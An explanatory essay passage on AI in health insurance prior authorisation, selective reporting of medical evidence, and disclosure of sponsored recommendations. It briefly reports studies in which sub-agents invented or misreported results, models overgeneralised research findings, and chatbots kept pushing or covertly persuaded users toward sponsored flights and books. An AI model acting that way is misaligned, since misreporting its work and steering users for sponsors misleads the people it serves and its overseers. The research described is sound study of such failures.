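Health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. This is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional, government-run Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024.

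Insurers have some good reasons to check treatment requests. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, a treatment for wounds, rose nearly 700% in two years and raised major concerns about fraud. Unnecessary treatment can also harm patients. Software could approve straightforward requests faster than a person can.

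But software that reviews a request for care can also filter selectively, by counting only some parts of the patient's medical record. Suppose an 84-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip. A tool that uses her age, diagnosis and mobility predicts that she can go home after 17 days, which is right for most patients like her. But she lives alone up two flights of stairs, and the tool doesn't use the note that mentions this. The insurer might then write to her, truthfully, that she can walk 50 metres and no longer needs daily nursing. She would have little reason to suspect that nobody considered the stairs, so she might not raise them in an appeal.

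### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute over such a tool concerns nH Predict, owned by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. nH Predict makes predictions but doesn't act on its own, so it is not an agent in the sense used here.

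Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare knew that patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projections. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient rather than to an average, it would have allowed less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day stay.

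UnitedHealthcare calls the allegations unfounded, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The company says that medical directors make every coverage decision under Medicare's criteria, and that the tool helps staff suggest and plan care. Medical directors may sign the denials, but the tool could still have shaped them if staff feared discipline for departing from its projection.

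No court has ruled on which account is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of an implied duty of good faith. He reasoned that the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. The case therefore depends on what UnitedHealthcare promised its members about how it would decide coverage, and it may not settle whether insurers in general can use such tools.

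In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that by October the case was moving towards class certification, when a judge decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

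Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Plaintiffs in a separate case allege that a Cigna system called PxDx let the insurer's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people.

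### What appeals reveal about denials

The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed. If only 0.2% of patients appealed, those reversals amount to about two in every thousand denials, and the figure doesn't show how many of the other 998 were wrong.

Better evidence comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The 19 insurers it reviewed denied 12% of June 2024 requests for places in skilled nursing facilities, which help people recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of the appeals.

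Of every 1,000 denials, the insurers reversed 171, upheld nine and received no appeal against the other 820. If all 820 unappealed denials were correct, about 17% of the denials were wrong. If the patients who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did, the figure would be 95%. The true figure is probably in between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, though some of the frailest patients may not have appealed despite having strong cases. Even 17% could be too high, since an insurer may reverse a denial only because the doctor has sent a document that was missing from the original request.

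A high reversal rate may mean that an insurer denies requests carelessly or that it readily corrects its mistakes, while a low rate may mean that it decides carefully or that it refuses to back down. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for rehabilitation facilities, but reversed only 36% and 43% of the denials that patients appealed. The inspector general could not tell from these figures how many denials were inappropriate and plans to examine a sample of case files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

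NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them. The insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures are consistent with the lawsuit, but they are weak evidence about nH Predict because they concern whether a patient could enter a facility, whereas the plaintiffs complain about when payment stopped. NaviHealth's patients may also have differed from the others.

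Appeals also can't show how often insurers wrongly approve care, since no patient appeals an approval. HEALTH CARE un-covered finds it suspicious that "the errors overwhelmingly run in one direction", but appeals could only have revealed wrongful denials.

Even a patient who wins an appeal may be harmed by the wait. HealthDay reports that patients usually stay in hospital until the decision, often for five or six days, and that the extra days raise their risk of infections and falls.

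### Medicare's experiment with AI reviewers

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. It should run until the end of 2031. Six private companies review the requests, and CMS has encouraged them to use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that a human clinician must review every denial and that the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay.

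HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts this share at up to 25% and quotes a warning from CMS's own actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS tried to limit this incentive by withdrawing the payment for a denial if the patient wins on appeal. It also pays less to companies with low quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, sued CMS to obtain.

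These safeguards look weak. Suppose a company wrongly denies a $1,000 procedure and earns $250. If patients appealed and won as often as they did with nursing facility denials, the company would lose its payment for 17% of these denials and keep an average of $207 per denial. A 10% quality penalty would still leave it about $187. On these terms, a wrong denial never loses the company money, because an appeal can only take back what it gained. CMS can threaten more serious consequences, and it warned one company that it would withhold payments over missed deadlines.

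Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent estimate of the pilot's effects in October, in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. They compared how use of the targeted services changed after the launch in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Relative to the other states, use of steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%.

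The requirement probably caused most of this fall. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in procedures that Medicare had planned to include but left out. The gap for injections narrowed from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, so early delays may account for part of the gap. For the other services, it hardly changed, from 21% to 18%.

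Neprash says researchers can't yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of making doctors ask permission, because doctors in the comparison states didn't have to ask.

CMS's letters show that the launch went badly. In February it told Genzeon, the company reviewing requests in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, when the limit was three. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In March CMS told Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, that doctors had complained of incomplete decision letters and blank ones, which give patients no reasons to dispute. Hanson cautions that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

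Approval rates seem to depend partly on who reviews the request. By the end of March, a contractor in Washington had approved 47% of the requests it decided, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests there were approved on the first attempt. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve everything automatically until its software was ready. Differences this large are unlikely to reflect only how sick the patients were.

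The pilot may not last until 2031. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal, but a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's funding. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December 2026.

### Rules written for insurers

Several American states require a clinician to make or review the decision to deny care. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. That would rule out ending coverage for the woman with the broken hip just because most patients like her go home after 17 days. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws.

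These laws protect fewer people than they seem to, because federal law exempts many large employers that pay for their workers' care themselves and overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. That override is also why most of the legal claims over nH Predict failed. Medicare Advantage plans must follow federal rules instead, and Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a 2024 rule bars them from using AI as the sole basis for a denial.

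The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have adopted it. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI, including tools they buy from other companies, and be ready to show it to regulators. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and gives customers no new rights. In 2026 about a dozen states began piloting an NAIC evaluation tool, a set of standard questions about where an insurer uses AI, how it manages the risks and what data its systems rely on.

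The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health cover. This category doesn't include AI used in a private insurer's decisions on claims, or an agent that chooses cover for a customer. High-risk systems are subject to duties that include human oversight and record-keeping. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027.

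The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed many of the remaining uses in an August 2025 opinion. The opinion tells national supervisors to expect insurers to keep records, explain outcomes, provide human oversight and offer customers redress, in proportion to the risk. Like the NAIC's bulletin, it interprets existing law. European patients therefore have less specific protection when an insurer uses AI to help refuse a claim than when it uses AI to set their premium.

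### Is a human reviewer enough?

Many of these rules depend on a person who can overrule the machine. Critics of WISeR doubt that this is enough, because busy clinicians often defer to software recommendations. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports EFF's view that a reviewer needs enough time to evaluate each request and the authority to reject the AI's recommendation. European data protection authorities have similarly said that a company cannot escape the rules on fully automated decisions by adding token human involvement.

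Reviewers must also see the whole record. If a tool gives the clinician a summary that leaves out the two flights of stairs, she may read it carefully, agree with the tool and still be wrong, because the selective filtering has misled her too.

Proper review need not be prohibitively expensive. According to EFF, two of the WISeR companies denied over 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. At the speed alleged in the Cigna lawsuit, one doctor could sign that many denials in less than six hours. Spending ten minutes reviewing each request would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly seven clinicians working full time for those three months.

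A regulator could test whether reviewers catch the tool's wrong denials by slipping in cases where the tool recommends denial but independent doctors have already agreed that the patient needs the treatment. If the reviewers signed nearly all of these denials, their signatures would be no reason to trust the decisions.

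## Medical research and advice: which evidence the agent reports

Much of the evidence on a treatment is lost before any AI agent looks for it. Companies and researchers leave some trials unpublished and publish others with a different main outcome from the one they planned to report. An agent can lose more evidence by missing a study in its search, rejecting a relevant one, or leaving a study's caveats out of its summary. But it could also recover some of the missing evidence by reading trial registers and regulators' files that few doctors have time for.

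### Trials that never reached the journals

The best-known measurement of this loss concerns antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his co-authors started with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

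| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, were positive, but the share in the FDA's files was 51%. The drugs did beat a placebo in the full data, but the articles made them look 32% more effective overall than that data did. Turner and his co-authors couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had turned them down.

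In the example of the twenty studies, the agent picked the five favourable ones. Here the selection happened years before the agent read the articles, so an agent that summarised all 51 without error would still report 94%.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* tracks 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, from FDA review to publication. The FDA judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published in journals. Ten of the 25 were presented as positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a lesser one. Another five articles reported the disappointing result but claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked. Someone who read only the abstracts would have seen 67 apparently successful trials and ten failures, although the true split across all 105 trials was about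 even.

### Switching the outcome

A trial's primary outcome is the measure that its researchers name in advance as the main test of the treatment. Naming it in advance matters because most trials measure many things. Suppose a useless drug is compared with a placebo on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their primary outcome after seeing the data can report one that looks significant and leave out the rest.

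Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, compared the register entries and articles of 292 randomised trials at German university medical centres to see how often the primary outcome changed. It changed at some point in 55% of the trials, and in 23% the change was major, for example because the researchers dropped the outcome or promoted a secondary one in its place. Of the 161 trials with a change, researchers reported the change in the article for two.

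Many of the changes were innocent, such as adding that family members would record a patient's seizures. Judging the changes was also partly subjective, since articles often don't make clear which outcome is primary. But other researchers have found similar results. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of mismatches between planned and published primary outcomes was 31%.

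In 14% of the German trials, the latest register entry agreed with the article, and only the entry's earlier versions showed the change. Hardly any doctor would read those versions before prescribing a drug, but an agent could check them for every trial it cites if its deployer told it to.

### Registration as a remedy

Trial registration is meant to make all trials visible, including those with unreported results. Researchers enter each trial in a public register before they know its result, so readers can see when a result is missing. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. A 2007 US law and its implementing rule require many trials to be registered within 21 days of enrolling their first patient and to have summary results posted within 12 months of their primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California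 universities*.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Published articles agreed with the FDA's verdict for all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, compared with roughly one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. The articles exaggerated the drugs' effect by about half as much as before. Registration probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the newer trials were about three times as large, and the results of a large trial may be harder to hide.

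One of the four drugs, vilazodone, still had a badly skewed record. The FDA's files contain seven trials of it, two positive and five negative. Both positive trials were published in journals, but Turner and colleagues found no article for any of the negative ones, and their list gives no register number for those five either. An agent that searched the journals and the register for vilazodone trials could truthfully report that two out of two had succeeded.

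Compliance with the reporting law is incomplete. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined, so the figure can't show whether compliance is improving. The law also doesn't cover most of the roughly 500,000 studies on the register, including phase 1 drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

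The FDA can fine offenders, but it has hardly tried. In July 2026, the enforcement page of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* site listed eight formal notices of noncompliance, the oldest from 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

People disagree about why results are missing from the register. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who work on such cases, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The cause matters because suppression would bias the results that remain, while accidents mostly wouldn't. An agent can't tell from a blank entry which explanation applies, but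 it can count the blanks and tell the user that, say, four of 12 registered trials never reported results.

### Relevant papers that the software rejects

To answer a medical question properly, researchers conduct a systematic review. They search databases with broad terms, which may turn up thousands of papers. They then screen the titles and abstracts and read in full only the papers that seem relevant. Screening is tedious, so many teams now use language models for it.

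Accuracy, the share of papers that such a tool sorts correctly, can be badly misleading. If a search returns 2,000 papers, of which 40 are relevant trials, a tool that rejects every paper is 98% accurate but finds none of the trials.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant trials kept | 0 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Irrelevant papers kept | 0 of 1,960 | 200 of 1,960 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 89.8% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
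| Lost evidence | 100% | 10% |

Tool A gets the higher accuracy score even though it rejects every paper. Recall is the share of relevant papers that a tool keeps, and lost evidence is 1 minus recall. The 200 unnecessary papers that tool B keeps take somebody a few hours to read, whereas nobody will look again at the 40 trials that tool A rejected.

This has happened with real tools. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test of 18 language models on three medical reviews. In one review, Gemma 7B was 96.17% accurate but found none of the 172 relevant papers, while Llama 3.1 8B was 91.8% accurate and found 82. Across all models and reviews, 46 of 54 attempts missed more than half of the relevant papers.

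Madeyski and colleagues suggest treating a missed relevant paper as ten times as bad as an irrelevant one kept. The ratio is a judgement, but the choice of measure can matter more than the choice between two good models. In a software-engineering study of 9,695 articles, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones, while the model that scored best on a measure weighted this way missed 5.8%.

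Most of the 18 models were small, and all are now old. Better systems can outperform people. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on GPT-4.1 that kept 96.7% of the relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. The researchers were testing their own system, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it also shows that human reviewers miss a good deal of evidence.

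Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, studied why models reject papers that people keep. They examined the disagreements in six software-engineering reviews, covering over 1,000 papers. The models often interpreted a term too narrowly. One model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as unrelated to the software industry, although Volvo Trucks develops software. In other cases the model got the paper's topic wrong, or the abstract never used the key term. Human screeners tended to keep such papers in case the full text was relevant, while the models rejected them. In a handful of cases, the human screeners were wrong.

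Missing terms may be a bigger problem for medical reviews because of how researchers write abstracts. Suppose a patient wants to know whether a blood-pressure drug also prevents headaches. If a trial found fewer headaches, the abstract will probably mention it, but if it found no difference, headaches may appear only in a table in the full paper. A tool that screens abstracts would then keep the favourable trial and drop the other one.

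Mäntylä and colleagues recommend running several models and concentrating human checks on borderline papers. Keeping every paper that at least one model selects will lose less evidence, but it can also keep many papers a human would exclude. In one of their reviews, two models would have kept 228 of 445 papers under that rule, while the human judge selected 33.

Even perfect screening can't recover a trial that nobody published. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a position paper on AI systems that do research, warns that these systems may widen this gap. A system trained on a literature without null results (those that find no effect) may confidently propose an idea that has already failed, and its papers then join the literature that the next system learns from. The paper concedes that its estimates are approximate, and the full cycle is still more a concern than an observed effect.

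### Caveats lost in the summary

Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced knee pain in 62 adults over eight weeks, and an agent summarises this as "the drug reduces arthritis pain". This reasonable-sounding summary also covers hip pain and effects beyond eight weeks, for which the trial provides no evidence.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured how often models overgeneralise research findings. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes: a finding about particular patients that became a claim about patients in general, past tense that became present tense, and a description that became a recommendation. The worst models, among them DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. For medical articles, the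 odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them about twice as likely to overgeneralise. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, although Claude models did comparatively well. All ten models are now out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The effect of the instruction is the more useful finding, because most deployers would try such an instruction first.

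Some overgeneralising is harmless or even right. If twenty good trials agree, "the drug reduces pain" is a fair summary, and doctors have to apply results to patients other than the 62 adults in the trial. But a reader can't tell from such a summary whether it rests on twenty trials or a single small one.

### Research agents and significant results

Agents have also begun to analyse data themselves, which gives them a new way to filter the evidence they report. Any dataset allows many reasonable analyses, depending on whom the researcher includes and how she measures the outcome. P-hacking means trying these analyses until one gives a significant result and reporting only that one. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) notes that automation increases this danger, because an agent can quickly go through many candidate results and keep the most favourable.

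The 2026 evidence is more reassuring than many people expected. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on two unpublished research questions and wrote up papers. Seven of the 11 people asked beforehand what would go wrong expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. The researchers read the agents' code and raw model calls and found nearly the reverse. The agents began with marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time. These were two case studies in AI research, and no drug company stood to gain from a positive result.

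In *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026), researchers gave coding agents the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known study of whether a higher minimum wage in New Jersey reduced employment in fast-food restaurants. They then changed one decision at a time and re-ran the agents' code to see how much each decision affected the result. Most of the difference came from how the agent measured employment and whether it adjusted for the restaurant chain. The agents seem to have chosen partly by what looked sensible, not purely by statistical significance. Claude also refused to pick out the most compelling finding, but the paper warns that this doesn't establish that Claude models resist letting the data steer their choices. A model may refuse an obvious request to cherry-pick and still drift towards an analysis that gives a significant result.

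Scientists normally guard against p-hacking by preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this doesn't carry over to analyses that a language model performs. A researcher could try fifty prompts and then preregister the one that gave the best answer. The remedy in the title is to commit in advance to using a model that doesn't exist yet, so that researchers can't test their prompts on it first.

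An honest agent must also judge how much each result should change its conclusions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true. For each one, models read the results of up to 16 related experiments and stated the probability that it was true.

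Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one as more likely about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%, where guessing would give 50%. But neither model's stated probabilities scored significantly better than always answering "50%". The researchers scored each stated probability p by (p − θ)², where θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" earns 0.25.

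The models also overreacted to evidence, and the order in which they read it affected their estimates. If a result ought to triple the odds of a hypothesis, a model that starts at 50% should move to 75%. A model that updates twice as strongly as it should, on the researchers' logarithmic scale, would multiply the odds by nine and move to 90%. If an agent already reads mostly favourable results, overreacting to them would make it even more overconfident.

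Training helped a good deal. A small model that Igoe and colleagues trained for the task outperformed both commercial models, though the researchers work for the company that built it. The evidence in their study came from laboratory and genetic research, so it is only a plausible guess that agents would weigh clinical trials equally badly.

### When members of the public ask

Users can miss the right answer even when the model is able to produce it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK responded to medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever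 they normally would, which for many was a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either question. The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions. Participants often left out symptoms the model needed. The model usually mentioned a relevant condition, but among other suggestions, and many participants didn't include it in their answer. When two participants described much the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

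So users also choose which facts to report, without knowing which ones matter. A good doctor makes up for this by asking questions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures that Bean and colleagues saw with real ones. That is a reason to be cautious about any agent that has passed only such tests.

The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but good evidence on them is scarce. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 publications on language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of the 678 publications on medical agents, the fastest-growing area, seven had such a design.

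The median randomised trial in that collection tested a model released 21 months earlier, and half of the trials that named a model didn't specify the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think the choice of model explains more of this lag than the slow pace of trials does. Most trials used a model family that its maker had abandoned, while those that used a family still under development were no further behind than other studies.

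### Who pays for the doctor's evidence tool

The agents and search tools that doctors use to find medical evidence make money in very different ways. UpToDate, a long-established reference that has added AI answers, sells subscriptions to doctors and hospitals and takes no advertising. OpenEvidence, a newer AI tool that has spread quickly among American doctors, is free to them and makes money from advertising, much of it for drugs. It also has agreements to use the full text of journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. This access improves its answers, but it also means that business deals partly determine which articles the tool can use in full.

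An advertisement beside an answer may change what a doctor prescribes even if it doesn't change the answer. DeJong and colleagues (2016) compared drug companies' payments to nearly 280,000 American doctors with what those doctors prescribed. Most of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted even one meal connected with a promoted drug prescribed it more than doctors who had accepted none. For desvenlafaxine, one of the newer antidepressants in Turner and colleagues' study, the odds of prescribing it were about twice as high. Sales staff may have taken lunch to doctors who already liked the drug, so the comparison doesn't prove that the meals caused the prescriptions, although companies keep paying for the meals.

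In a worse case, sponsors influenced the tool itself. Practice Fusion gave American doctors free software for patient records, funded partly by advertising. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145m to settle criminal and civil investigations. The US Justice Department said that an opioid manufacturer had paid it nearly $1m for an alert that prompted doctors to consider opioids when treating pain. Doctors who saw the alert had no reason to think it was an advertisement. Drug companies had helped to design such alerts, including choosing the medical guidelines they were based on.

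As with chatbots, subscriptions remove the advertising, but some of the people who would benefit most can't afford them. A health service or charity could pay instead, as several countries already do for access to the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews.

### What a medical user would need to see

Each of these losses suggests something an agent could record. Before searching, it could save its search terms, the databases it will use, and a precise question that specifies the patients, treatment, outcome and time period. Anyone could then see whether the agent had set out to study pain after a year and ended up reporting pain after eight weeks. The deployer's system would have to save this record automatically and keep every attempt. Otherwise, a deployer could try out searches before recording one, much as a researcher could try out prompts.

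The agent should also report how many papers it excluded and why. Systematic reviews already include this information in a standard diagram that shows the number of papers at each stage, from the search to the final selection. An agent might report that it found 1,240 papers, rejected 1,180 based on their abstracts and 41 after reading them in full, and used 19. If it added that it had rejected 300 because the abstract didn't mention the outcome, a doctor would know to check those papers for relevant trials the agent had missed.

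Finally, the agent's answer should include null results and trials whose results were never reported. For vilazodone, a fair answer would be that two of the seven trials in the FDA's files were positive, and that the five negative ones have no journal article. A patient can understand that sentence without knowing what a primary outcome is. To give such an answer, the agent has to read regulators' files as well as journals, and these files may not exist for older drugs or for treatments such as surgery.

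The full record would be far too much for a question about a sore throat, and few patients would read it even for a serious question. It would mostly help doctors and anyone who checks the agent on patients' behalf. It would not have helped the participant whom the model told to lie down in a dark room, because that person needed an agent that asked how suddenly the headache had started.

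## Disclosing how options were ranked and selected

A medical agent that reported its searches and exclusions would disclose far more than most rules now require. Suppose an agent recommends a £10,000 loan. Its deployer could truthfully tell the borrower any one of five things about the recommendation while withholding the other four.

| What the deployer discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | "You are talking to an AI." |
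| Sponsorship | "Lender A pays us if you borrow from it." |
| Intent | "We have told this agent to favour lenders that pay us." |
| Selection rule | "We rank loans by total cost to you." |
| Candidate pool | "We searched 15 of about 40 lenders and are showing you three of 12 quotes." |

The rule an agent uses to select options can differ from the deployer's intent, which is what the deployer told the agent to achieve. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, for example, some models kept recommending sponsored flights after being told to act only for the customer.

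### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice identifying a chatbot as AI on 1,500 UK adults. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted with an OpenAI model that argued for the policy, and then rated it again. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label and also read what the chatbot was trying to do.

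Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label alone. The study was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% falsely remembered seeing one. An identity notice may have more effect where people can't otherwise tell, such as when an agent phones them.

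In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, labels on written financial advice also seemed to have limited effects, which depended on whether the label was accurate. An AI label may have made people read more critically. When advice was labeled as an expert's, differences in style affected how readable people found it more than how much they trusted it. A false expert label could therefore do harm. The participants judged short texts and reported how much they would rely on them, so they had no money at stake.

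Many agents also add a disclaimer, such as "This is general information, not financial advice." Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position and prominence of such disclaimers in finance, medicine and general information about AI. Neither significantly changed how much people thought the disclaimer influenced them. Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence.

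This is weak evidence. Todkar is a school student who collected 378 ratings from 52 people, most of them highly educated. People who saw no disclaimer still rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one, so the question can't have measured influence very well. The paper also doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer, so it can't show that disclaimers create overconfidence.

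### Labelling what is sponsored

The best evidence on sponsorship labels comes from Salvi and colleagues, who recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real books and chose one to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top. The others used a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed five books at a time. In one version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.

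| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion that the model had to conceal | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

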